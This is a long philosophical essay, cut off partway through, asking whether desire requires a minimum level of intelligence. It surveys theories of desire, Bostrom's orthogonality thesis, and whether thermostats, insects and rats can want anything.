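# Does having desires require a minimum level of intelligence?

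## Where does the question come from, and what exactly is being asked?

A desire is the state of mind of wanting something, such as a drink of water, news of an old friend or a win at chess. People often explain what someone did by mentioning a desire. They might say that a chess player moved her rook because she wanted to win. Nobody explains a stone's fall that way, because a stone doesn't want to reach the ground. The chess player also differs from the stone in being able to think, learn and plan. So one may wonder whether the two differences are connected, and whether a thing must have some minimum level of intelligence to want anything.

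Almost everyone agrees that a chess player has desires and a stone does not. The cases in between are less clear, and *True Believers*, by the philosopher Dennett (1981), discusses many of them. Dennett describes a clam that will not relax its grip on its shell until it is convinced that the danger has passed, a chess computer that declines to take a knight because it does not want to lose a rook later, a thermostat that shuts off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, and some varieties of apple tree that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always wants the best way to ground. Dennett argued that this way of talking gives useful predictions in all these cases. It is harder to say how much of it is literally true, and people who agree about the chess player and the stone disagree about which of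 the other descriptions are.

In *The Principles of Psychology*, whose preface dates from 1890, James (1918) ran into the same difficulty with reflexes and instincts, which look automatic but bring about the same ends that an animal pursues deliberately at other times. He took the pursuit of ends, together with choice, as the mark of a mind, but he also called the boundary of the mental "certainly vague" and advised psychologists to let their science be as vague as its subject.

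### Desires, beliefs and goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. Typically she will make herself a cup. If she can't, she will feel the urge to, enjoy the thought of tea, keep returning to it, and judge that tea would be a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these things make her state a desire and which merely tend to accompany it. We can ask whether desire requires intelligence without a full theory of desire, and the usual starting point is a story of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective then writes down "butter", that mistake is in the record.

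Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief represents how things are, and it is mistaken if they are otherwise. To desire a state of affairs is to count it as something to bring about. If Nora believes there is tea in the cupboard and there is none, her belief is mistaken. If she wants tea and has none, nothing is wrong with her desire, but the world has to change for it to be satisfied.

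This is a picture more than a definition, and attempts to make it precise run into trouble. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) examined the philosopher Michael Smith's version. On Smith's account, a person's belief that something is so tends to disappear when they have a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire that it be so tends to survive the perception and dispose them to act. But an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, and a fair-weather football fan really wants her team to win but stops wanting it when the team starts losing. Requiring the driver to take the appearance at face value would fix the first case, but that already means believing it, so the definition of belief would be circular. Sobel and Copp thought that versions about how beliefs and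 desires *ought* to behave meet much the same problem. The picture is still clear enough to distinguish beliefs from desires in ordinary cases. But nobody can use it to determine whether a clam wants anything, which is why theories of desire matter to the question.

The word "desire" is also broader in philosophy than in conversation. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, notes that it often serves as a technical term for any motivational state. In that sense, a rat's hunger can count as a desire just as a politician's ambition can. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desires by their role in producing action together with beliefs, without reference to feelings. If that account is right, whether a creature is intelligent enough to want something is a separate question from whether it feels anything. Some philosophers dispute even the direction of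 fit. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* argues that desires can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can, because they represent how good or bad an option is for the creature.

People want some things for their own sake and others because of what they lead to. Nora boils water only because she wants tea, so boiling the water is an instrumental goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. People often want the same thing in both ways. The encyclopedia gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise.

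### Bostrom's passage

A few lines by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, linked the question of whether desires require a minimum level of intelligence to artificial intelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a very intelligent machine need not want any of the things people want. Its one fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

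Bostrom used "intelligence" fairly narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. It doesn't include good judgment about what is worth wanting. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom took no stand on that, but pointed out that the man could still be an excellent planner, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

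Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal, so it seems that how well an agent searches and what it searches for can vary separately. Bostrom asked his readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point stands for a logically possible agent, with some exceptions. The thesis is named after the graph's axes, which are at right angles, or "orthogonal". It is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom added in a footnote that it does not imply that an arbitrary combination would be easy to build.

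Bostrom gave the exceptions in the same paragraph, calling them "some weak constraints". A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would take up a lot of memory. For an agent to "have" a set of motivations (the quotation marks are Bostrom's), they may need to be functionally integrated with how it makes decisions, which would take processing power and perhaps intelligence. And an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

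The question of a minimum comes from the remark about "having" motivations. Bostrom did not explain it further, but an example shows why someone might believe it. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a file in its memory containing the words "bring about world peace", and the software that steers it never opens the file. It would be odd to say that the machine desires world peace. To count as a desire, the goal would have to make a systematic difference to what the machine decides, which is what functional integration amounts to. Something in the machine would then have to read the goal and select some options over others because of it. That takes machinery, but Bostrom's "perhaps" leaves open whether the machinery must count as intelligence.

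Two years later, Bostrom put a revised version of the paragraph into his book *Superintelligence*. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post, prints the two wordings together. The revision drops the word "weak" and says only that some qualifications could be added to the picture. In 2012 Bostrom mentioned memory as something that complex motivations need, but in 2014 he listed it with processing power, "and perhaps intelligence", among the demands of integration. He also made a smaller change, from what an agent may need in order to "have" motivations to what may be needed for it "to be correct to say" that the agent has them. This may only be a tidier sentence, though it would suit those philosophers who think that having a desire consists in behaving in ways that justify others in interpreting you as having it. The post welcomes the new wording but still treats the qualifications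 as more damaging than Bostrom allowed.

Other early readers did not mention the point about integration. The philosopher John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), went through the thesis phrase by phrase. He noticed that Bostrom never defines "final goal" in the book, and suggested that it means a goal to which an agent fits everything else it does. But in discussing the words "more or less", he mentioned only two qualifications, which concern complex goals and the goal of making oneself stupider. *Superintelligence 9*, a page from an online reading group on the book, gives only the same two.

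### One question or several?

Bostrom's remarks about complex motivations and about "having" motivations concern different limits, though they are easy to confuse because in both he says that a system may be too simple to want something.

One limit is the least intelligence needed to have a particular desire, called here its *content threshold*. In the reading group, a participant observed that humans can have goals that a cow cannot even conceive of. Dennett gives the everyday example of ordering a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. He asks how a creature without language could come to have a desire that specific. The threshold applies to having the desire, not to being able to satisfy it. Another participant brought up the goal of computing a thousand digits of Chaitin's constant, a number whose digits no computer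 program can keep calculating one after another, as it can with pi. An agent that tries may well fail, but that wouldn't prove it lacked the goal. People also seem able to want something impossible, such as never to have been born, although some theorists would call that a wish and keep the word "desire" for things one could act on.

The other limit, called here the *possession threshold*, is the least intelligence, if any, that a thing needs to have any desire at all. Bostrom's remark about integration concerns this threshold, because it holds for every motivation, however simple.

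Content and possession thresholds look quite different on his graph. Suppose intelligence runs upwards and each possible goal has its own column. A content threshold rules out agents at the bottom of one column, up to a height that depends on the goal, so the region of possible agents has an uneven lower edge. A possession threshold rules out agents in a strip along the bottom of the whole graph. Its height is the lowest content threshold of any goal. So a proof that cows cannot want to settle a conjecture in number theory would not show whether clams want anything, since a clam needs only one desire, however simple. But if there is a possession threshold above zero, every desire has a content threshold at least as high.

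(The mind that wants to be stupid runs into neither limit. It has its desire, and it has its intelligence too, for a while. What Bostrom doubted is that the combination would last.)

There may be no sharp line between having desires and having none. James's remark about vagueness would fit a blurred border with clear cases on either side, as with baldness. More radically, being a desire may itself be a matter of degree, so that a simple animal has states that are desires to some extent. Some theories lean this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of them on which a creature has a desire if it shows enough of the features that go with desiring, where "enough" is often left rather vague. Being a desire to some extent is different from being a weak desire. Someone who would quite like a cup of tea has a weak desire, but it is fully a desire.

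The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean a general ability to solve many kinds of problems, as Bostrom's phrase about means-ends reasoning "in general" suggests. It can also mean a specific capacity, such as learning from rewards or planning a few moves ahead. A chess computer, for example, plans very well but can do nothing else. The difference matters because theories of desire tend to name specific capacities. On one widely held view, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, so a creature needs beliefs about what its actions lead to. On another view, it needs to represent things and use those representations to drive a certain kind of learning, which it could do without being able to move or feel. Neither view requires general problem-solving skill. Whether they set a minimum level of *intelligence* depends on whether the capacities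 they name count as intelligence, so two people who agree about everything a rat can do may still give opposite answers. Memory and processing power are not intelligence either, as Bostrom implies by listing them separately. If integration needed only those, desire would have a minimum requirement other than intelligence.

Finally, desires can be confused with goals. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and Bostrom allowed that it might hold even for a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, provided someone could build it to pursue any goal they chose. Such a system could have a final goal without having desires, so the minimum intelligence needed for desires would not necessarily be the minimum needed for goals. Danaher said he had a hard time imagining such a system, partly because it is so unclear what would count as the counterpart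 of a desire.

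## What does each theory of desire require of the one who desires?

Most theories of desire identify Nora's desire for tea with one of its usual signs, such as her readiness to make some or her pleasure in the thought of it. These signs nearly always occur together in a healthy adult, so the choice of sign matters mainly for simpler creatures. An animal that can act may be unable to judge that anything is good, and perhaps unable to enjoy anything.

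### Being disposed to act

Anscombe wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is "trying to get". But people don't always try to get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a mango but has none and won't go shopping for one, though she would get one if it were more convenient. So on the simplest action theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about.

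If desiring something is just being disposed to act in ways that bring it about, desire requires almost nothing. The usual wording restricts this theory to organisms, but a thermostat is also disposed to do what brings the room to 20 degrees. If such a disposition is all there is to desire in an animal, it is hard to see why being alive should make the difference. One could reply that a thermostat doesn't really act, because acting means doing something on purpose. But having a purpose is much like having a desire, so the theory would come close to explaining desire in terms of itself.

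The usual objection to the simple theory is that it implies a woman who stutters wants to stutter, since she is disposed to act in ways that make her stutter. Michael Smith avoids this by defining desire as a disposition to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring about the thing desired. If the woman came to believe that talking faster would make her stutter, she would have no tendency to talk faster. By contrast, Janet, who wants mangoes, will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend's house, depending on where she thinks they are.

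So a creature that desires anything must be capable of beliefs about what its actions lead to. It doesn't need many, they needn't be true, and it needn't have any at the moment. A castaway with no idea how to get home still wants to go home, because he would light a fire if he came to believe that it would bring a ship. This theory still requires more than the simple theory does, and it makes whether a creature can have desires depend partly on whether it can have beliefs. Dennett is willing to treat a thermostat as if it had beliefs, whereas Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for varied behaviour that no single mechanism explains.

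Smith's version also has counterexamples. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that he will double fault if he serves in a certain way. He gets nervous, and the belief makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau handle this case with a variant that defines desires by their biological function, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise. In this variant, a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions. The tennis player's belief isn't a desire, because its function isn't to cause double faults. This variant doesn't obviously require more intelligence than Smith's, but it does require the right kind of history, because a state's biological function depends on how the state came about.

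Warren Quinn imagines a man, radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he gets nothing out of turning the radios on. He passes Smith's test, because he will press whatever button he believes will turn the radio on. But many philosophers find it hard to believe that he *wants* the radios on. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) describe a reply by two of their contributors, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who doubt that radioman would be any less puzzling if he thought it good to turn on radios, since that opinion would be puzzling too. They suggest that he has only an urge and may lack wider dispositions, such as a tendency to make long-term plans or policies.

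That reply would protect the action theory, but if every desire involved a tendency to make long-term plans, most animals would have no desires, and perhaps small children wouldn't either. Döring and Eker claim only that desires *might* involve such tendencies. Other philosophers think the radioman example shows that the action theory is wrong to define desire by dispositions to act.

### Taking pleasure in something

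Radioman gets no enjoyment from radios. Galen Strawson thought that desire is more closely linked to being pleased than to acting. On a simple version of his theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be so, or displeased when it seems not to be.

Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and care intensely about the local weather. They have thoughts and emotions, but they cannot behave in any way and have no disposition to. If sunshine would please them and rain would upset them, it seems natural to say that they want sunshine, but Smith's theory implies that they want nothing. Strawson made his creatures intelligent, but a theory that ties desire to pleasure doesn't require that. A much duller creature that merely enjoyed the sun would meet the same condition, as long as things could seem to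 it to be one way or another.

Critics object that people are pleased *because* they got what they wanted, so this view mistakes an effect of desire for the desire itself. A theory that identifies desires with dispositions can partly answer this objection, because a disposition can help to explain what it gives rise to, as a glass's fragility helps to explain why it broke. The objection is a bigger problem for Carolyn Morillo's theory, which identifies desires with episodes of pleasure themselves. She argued that these episodes are releases of dopamine, a chemical messenger, by the brain's reward system, and that together with beliefs they cause action.

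In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies revises Strawson's account because of another problem. Charlotte would like to watch an odd sport again, but only because she doesn't know whether she will ever have the chance. She would lose interest if she came to believe either that she would or that she wouldn't. So she has the desire even though she isn't disposed to feel pleasure when she believes it will be satisfied. Smithies therefore replaces believing with imagining. On this account, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine that it isn't so. Charlotte meets this condition, but radioman doesn't, because the thought of a radio playing gives him no pleasure.

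This change raises the minimum, because a creature must now be able to imagine how things could be as well as enjoy how they are. Smithies considers whether this requirement wrongly denies desires to animals. He thinks many animals meet it, since they can picture food without having abstract concepts or being aware that they are picturing it. But he accepts that some primitive creatures may feel pleasure and displeasure without being able to imagine how things could be different. He says these creatures have likes and dislikes but no desires, so the ability to imagine is a possession threshold on his account.

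Experiments on rats by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge separate motivation from pleasure. As Smithies describes them, rats with raised dopamine run faster to sugary food but don't lick their lips any more often when they eat it. They can even be keen to eat food that they seem to find disgusting. Rats with depleted dopamine take little interest in food, and may starve unless someone feeds them, but they show the usual signs of pleasure when fed something sweet. These findings count against Morillo's claim that dopamine release *is* pleasure, but they don't show whether desire is the motivation or the pleasure. Berridge describes the rats with raised dopamine as "wanting" without "liking". Smithies thinks it more likely that these rats are like radioman, driven towards food that they don't, strictly speaking, want.

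A thinker that felt nothing would be the reverse of a Weather Watcher. In the blog post *What desire is*, Sinhababu (2005) describes the Neutrals, who are exactly like us except that they can't feel pleasure or displeasure. A Neutral father who sees his baby crawling towards a busy street will rush to grab it, with all his attention on the child. He feels no fear as he runs, and no horror afterwards when he imagines what could have happened. Sinhababu thought that a desire must both motivate and involve pleasure or displeasure, so he concluded that the Neutrals act without desires. A commenter readily said that they do have desires, and invented the Listful, who have states that feel just like desires but never move them to act. Sinhababu thought it clear that the Listful desire nothing, but admitted that the Neutrals were the harder case. He also allowed that the word "desire" may express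 two concepts, one for any motivating state and one only for states that involve feeling.

If there are two concepts of desire, some of the disagreement about minimum intelligence is about which one people have in mind. On a pleasure theory, though, the Neutrals definitely have no desires, however well they plan.

### Seeing something as good

Radioman also sees no point in what he does. According to a view that may go back to Socrates, to want something is to think it good. This explains why judging that you ought to go to a school meeting seems enough to make you go. David Lewis argued that the view leads to contradictions in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, because a rational person revises beliefs and desires differently in response to new evidence. Others have tried to reformulate the view to avoid his argument.

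Stampe and Graham Oddie avoided the problem by saying that to desire something is for it to appear good to you, rather than to believe that it is good. They compare this to the way a man in the street can look like Mikhail Gorbachev to you even though you are sure he isn't. Likewise, a third drink can look good to someone who believes it would be bad. Stampe pointed out that you can consistently say that something is good but doesn't seem good. It is much odder to say that you want something that doesn't seem good at all.

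T. M. Scanlon explained desire in terms of reasons rather than goodness. He held that the desires that motivate us are judgments about what we have reason to do. He also described a kind of desire that consists in directed attention, in which a person keeps thinking of something in a favourable light and her attention keeps being drawn to considerations in its favour. To have such a desire, a creature would have to attend to things *as* reasons, not merely notice them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this account may be too narrow, because desires also direct attention to things that are not reasons. Someone who wants Ohio State to win a football game will also notice people talking about the game, which is not a reason for Ohio State to win.

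Rats are a difficult case for all these theories. They seem to want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, but they do not seem to have a concept of the good, or even a way of perceiving goodness from which they might develop one. If rats can want things without these abilities, people may not need them to want things either. Lauria and Deonna raise the same worry about Lauria's own theory, on which desiring something means representing it as what *ought* to be. Babies seem to have desires, but it is hard to believe they represent anything so complicated.

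Alex Gregory, who thinks that desires are beliefs about reasons for action, could reply that animals may have a minimal grasp of reasons, or that they may have drives but no desires. The first reply could lower the minimum intelligence needed for desire until it excluded almost nothing. If a rat grasps a reason to run whenever it sees a cat and runs, then saying that it grasps a reason adds little to saying that it runs. The second reply keeps the theory demanding, but it implies that we are wrong whenever we say that a rat wants something, and it depends on a disputed distinction between desires and drives such as hunger. Smithies offers a middle position. He thinks that being pleased by something is a way of evaluating it, more primitive than believing it to be good, so an animal can favour food without having any thought about value. But a creature would then need feelings to desire anything.

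Timothy Schroeder objects to Scanlon on different grounds, arguing from neuroscience that the brain structures responsible for motivation are distinct from those for perception, memory and belief. If motivation came from judgments about reasons, one would expect the two sets of structures to be more closely connected. His own theory starts from the structures he thinks produce motivation.

### Learning from results

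Schroeder was developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, and Dretske's theory is easiest to understand through the example of a thermostat. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine sitting in a friend's house when the garage door opens. The day has got warmer, which has bent a metal strip in the thermostat and let an electric current start the motor. This explains why the door opened when it did, but not why the thermostat is connected to the garage door rather than the furnace. Perhaps someone wired it that way because the open door cools the house or lets the dog out in warm weather, or perhaps as a joke.

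Dretske called the first kind of cause a triggering cause and the second a structuring cause. He thought that when we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, we are giving structuring causes. His example was a rat learning to press a lever for food.

1. A light goes on in the cage, and some state of the rat's brain reliably occurs when it does. At first this state has no effect on the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing.
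3. After enough repetitions, the brain state that goes with the light begins to cause pressing.

The brain state acquired this role because it indicated that the light was on. Dretske held that it came to represent the light as a result, and he counted it as a simple belief. The desire made food matter to this process. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) describes a "pure desire" for a result as a tendency for such links between internal states and movements to form when a movement leads to that result. So a creature's desires determine what counts as a reward for it, and learning gives its internal states their roles.

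The thermostat comes close to meeting these conditions. Its metal strip controls the furnace because the strip indicates the temperature. But an engineer made that connection for their own reasons. Nothing in the thermostat strengthens or weakens a connection because of what it leads to. If someone wires it to the garage door, it will keep opening the door every warm day, whatever this does to the house. So what the engineer wanted provides the structuring explanation, leaving nothing for a desire of the thermostat's to explain. An insect whose behaviour was entirely inborn would seem to be in the same position, with natural selection in place of the engineer.

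Learning of this sort doesn't require much of a brain. Lockery and Stich found that Dretske's scheme fitted experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. If experimenters repeatedly pair activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, the slug's response to that neuron gets stronger, while its response to an unpaired neuron does not. This is classical conditioning, in which the shock comes whatever the slug does. Dretske's definition of a desire involves a movement that brings about a result, so it better fits learning from the results of one's own behaviour. Lockery and Stich report that *Aplysia*, or its close relatives, can also learn this way.

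Ludwig thinks that Dretske's account makes desires depend too much on the past. Suppose someone came into existence five minutes ago as a fully formed adult. We would still explain what she does by what she believes and wants, although she has had no time to learn anything. Millikan and Papineau face a similar problem, since she has no evolutionary history either. Ludwig also points out that what a belief leads someone to do depends on what else they believe and want. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, hit you, or start plotting your downfall. Learning that connects one brain state with one movement couldn't explain this. A defender of Dretske can say that learning gives a state a role in combination with others. Ludwig replies that simple reward is then no longer a model of how the state gets that role. His detailed arguments are about belief, but he thinks that similar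 ones apply to desire.

Lockery and Stich doubted that learning of this kind could account for thoughts as specific as ours. A bird that has eaten foul-tasting monarch butterflies also avoids viceroys, which look the same but taste fine. The bird may have learned something about monarchs, about foul-tasting monarchs, or about anything that looks like a monarch, and they argued that Dretske's theory gives no satisfactory way to tell which. Their objection is more about content thresholds than about the possession threshold. It suggests that a creature needs more than such learning to have a desire as specific as a human one, but leaves open whether a sea slug can have crude desires.

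### From reward to expected value

Schroeder's version drops the movement from the definition. A creature desires something, on his theory, if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains the mechanism. The reward system keeps track of two quantities, the reward that the creature is getting now and the reward that the system predicted for this moment shortly before. The learning signal is the difference:

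learning signal = reward received − reward expected

A positive signal makes whatever the creature did to get the reward more likely in future, and a negative signal makes it less likely. Suppose Juan, who is learning to dance, takes a step back at the right time and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive signal, the smile was a reward, so Juan wanted it or something it stood for, such as her approval. His desire is a lasting feature of how the system is organised, so he still has it when he is asleep.

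This theory does not require an ability to move or feel. A creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them, feeling bad about clouds or doing anything to bring sunshine about, provided that its representations of sunny days drove the right sort of learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this is hard to accept. Schroeder's answer is that desire is a natural kind, like water. People first identified water by how it looked and tasted, and chemists later discovered what it was. Similarly, Schroeder thinks, people identified desire with the help of acting, enjoying and attending, and neuroscientists found the common cause of all three in the reward system. That cause might exist somewhere without its usual effects. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that the link with action is part of the meaning of "desire".

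Pober accepts Schroeder's general approach but thinks desires should be identified with the *expectation* of reward. He describes Marge, who is sure that she will hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. If, as Schroeder holds, desiring something means being organised so that getting it counts as a reward, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs all along, even while the thought of them disgusted her. Pober's minimum therefore includes a kind of prediction, though the system makes it automatically and doesn't need to reason.

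Peter Carruthers gives prediction a larger role in a post on The Brains Blog, which presents part of his 2025 book *Explaining Our Actions*. For Carruthers, a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When someone considers doing something, she imagines the outcome, and valuation networks in her brain respond with some pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of how she represents the outcome and contributes to a computation of expected value, in which, roughly, each possible result counts for more the better it is and the likelier it is. Pleasure represents biological value, though a person needn't know any biology to have a desire. It comes in degrees, as loudness does, and has no sentence-like structure.

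Carruthers agrees with Smithies that desire depends on pleasure and on representing what isn't yet the case. But Smithies takes pleasure to be a feeling, whereas Carruthers thinks it can be unconscious, and cites signals from the gut about sugar and fat. He also distinguishes desires of this kind from goals, which he says philosophers often confuse with them. A planner without any pleasure might therefore have goals but no desires in his sense. Many philosophers would object that he has described an evaluation and called it a desire. He accepts part of this, since he thinks the world has to change to match the intention that results from a desire. The only part of the desire itself that works like that is an automatic urge to act, which he thinks affects decisions only indirectly.

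### How much intelligence do the theories require?

None of these theories requires everything that Bostrom counted as intelligence. On Smith's theory, a creature needs some means-ends reasoning, since it has to connect actions with results. Carruthers requires it to foresee and weigh outcomes. Gregory requires beliefs about reasons, which a good planner might not have. Dretske requires learning, so on his theory a brilliant planner whose wiring never changed would have no desires. Strawson's theory and the simple action theory require no intelligence in Bostrom's sense. So even if every desire requires some mental ability, it doesn't follow that a creature must reach a certain level on a single scale of intelligence to have desires.

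The table applies the theories to four cases, the last of which is a thinker that plans, acts and has beliefs but feels nothing. Some entries are conditional because they depend on facts about insects, rats or the thinker that the theories leave open.

| Theory | Least capacity required | Thermostat | Insect | Rat | Thinker that feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple action theory | A disposition to bring something about | Yes, unless only organisms count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
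| Smith | Beliefs about what actions lead to | Only if it has beliefs | Only if it has such beliefs | Yes, if it has such beliefs | Yes |
| Millikan, Papineau | A state with the biological function of producing action | No | Yes, if it has such a state | Yes | Depends on its history |
| Strawson | Pleasure or displeasure at how things seem | No | Only if it feels | Yes, if it feels | No |
| Smithies | Pleasure in what one imagines | No | Only if it feels and imagines | Yes, if it feels and imagines | No |
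| Stampe, Oddie | Things appearing good | No | Doubtful | Disputed | Only if things can seem good without feeling |
| Gregory | Beliefs about reasons | No | Doubtful | Disputed | Yes, if it has such beliefs |
| Dretske | Learning that gives internal states their jobs | No | Yes, if it learns from results | Yes | Only if it learns this way |
| Schroeder | Representations that drive reward-based learning | No | Yes, if it learns this way | Yes | Only if it learns this way |
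| Carruthers | Representing outcomes with pleasure built in | No | Only if it evaluates outcomes this way | Yes, if it evaluates outcomes this way | Only if it has unconscious pleasure |

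## Does a thermostat want anything?

A thermostat does very little, so if it wants the room to be warm, then wanting something takes hardly any intelligence, or none. The simplest kind contains two thin strips of different metals, welded together. When the room warms up, one metal expands more than the other, so the double strip bends until it opens a switch and turns the heater off. When the room cools, the strip straightens and closes the switch, which turns the heater back on. This keeps the room within a range of a few degrees in most weather.

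We can explain how a thermostat behaves without mentioning desires. According to the simple action theory, it still has a desire, and some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that talk of its beliefs and desires can be more than a figure of speech.

### Three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that a thermostat could want something. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

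McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, and off when it is a degree above. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. When it believes the room is too cold, it sends a message to the furnace. In his account, it has no other beliefs, even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. McCarthy didn't think it had to understand the concept "too cold", because those words are part of our language and not the thermostat's.

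He accepted that engineers can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them, and admitted that he was defending the practice partly as a provocation. But he thought that such a simple machine makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves. He also described how mental language helped with a repair. It was too hot upstairs in his house, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the hot water. Neither was mistaken; a controller was trying to shut off the water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck.

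McCarthy didn't ascribe beliefs to everything. He preferred to explain a thing's behaviour with as few beliefs as possible, and we can explain a stone's without any. He also remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. So on his view, complexity doesn't qualify a machine for goals. The machine needs states that vary with its surroundings, and behaviour that makes sense given those states and a goal. A thermostat can meet these conditions with only a bending strip and a switch.

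Usefulness is weak evidence of truth, though. A sailor can navigate by treating the sun as if it circled the earth. McCarthy's story suggests that a plumber might find the fault sooner by thinking of the controller as trying to do something, but it doesn't show whether the controller was trying to do anything.

### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to trace the electric currents through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine works as designed and predicts its move from its program. The best chess computers of the time were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. A human opponent did better to take the intentional stance, which treats the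 machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The opponent would then expect the most rational move, given the aim of winning and what the computer knew about the position.

In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the computer *really* has beliefs and desires. He said we could call them "belief-analogues" if we liked, because the predictions would be the same. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense.

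This seems to attribute desires to far too many things. Dennett considered the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. He rejected this case because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the stance adds nothing and the desire is invented to fit.

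But the stance doesn't add much for a thermostat either, at least for an engineer who knows how one works. If that disqualified the thermostat, whether something has desires would depend on how much the observer knows, which Dennett wanted to avoid. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, so they need the stance for people no more than the engineer needs it for a thermostat. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians foresee every movement of his fingers as he dials. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

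Dennett doesn't rule out that a thermostat has beliefs and desires, though he calls it about as degenerate a case as anyone could find interesting. He finds it hard to say what those beliefs and desires are about. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and an engineer could use the same mechanism to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The most we can say is that it wants some quantity to be higher or lower.

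Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can make out people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Nobody could simply connect this machine to a train, because its internal states suit only one sort of surroundings, and they change if the surroundings change. We can say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. Dennett sees no "magic moment" between the simple thermostat and this machine, or between this machine and a human being, though he thinks the differences of degree are enormous.

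These additions affect what a system can want more than whether it wants anything. Each one allows the thermostat's states to be about something more specific, and Dennett doesn't name a point below which a system has no desires. A critic could reply that a desire must be *for* something. If only what someone happened to connect the bare thermostat to settles whether its states concern heat, water or speed, then perhaps it has no desire at all, rather than a very vague one.

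### Many ways of getting food

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with much of Dennett's approach but thought that describing a thermostat in terms of beliefs and desires is false, not merely uninformative. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he asked why anyone should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when chemistry can explain each movement more deeply and exactly. We often don't know the chemistry, but that isn't a sufficient reason. He answered that beliefs and desires can group together pieces of behaviour that have nothing else in common, and he called this the unity condition.

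1. Take a range of things that the system does, together with the circumstances in which it does them.
2. Find a goal such that, on every one of these occasions, the system did what it thought would achieve the goal.
3. Look for a mechanical rule that covers the same occasions. Such a rule connects one kind of sensory input with one kind of movement, perhaps with a few adjustable quantities such as direction and distance.
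4. If there is such a rule, the explanation by beliefs and desires is false. If there is none, and only the goal unites the occasions, the explanation is legitimate.

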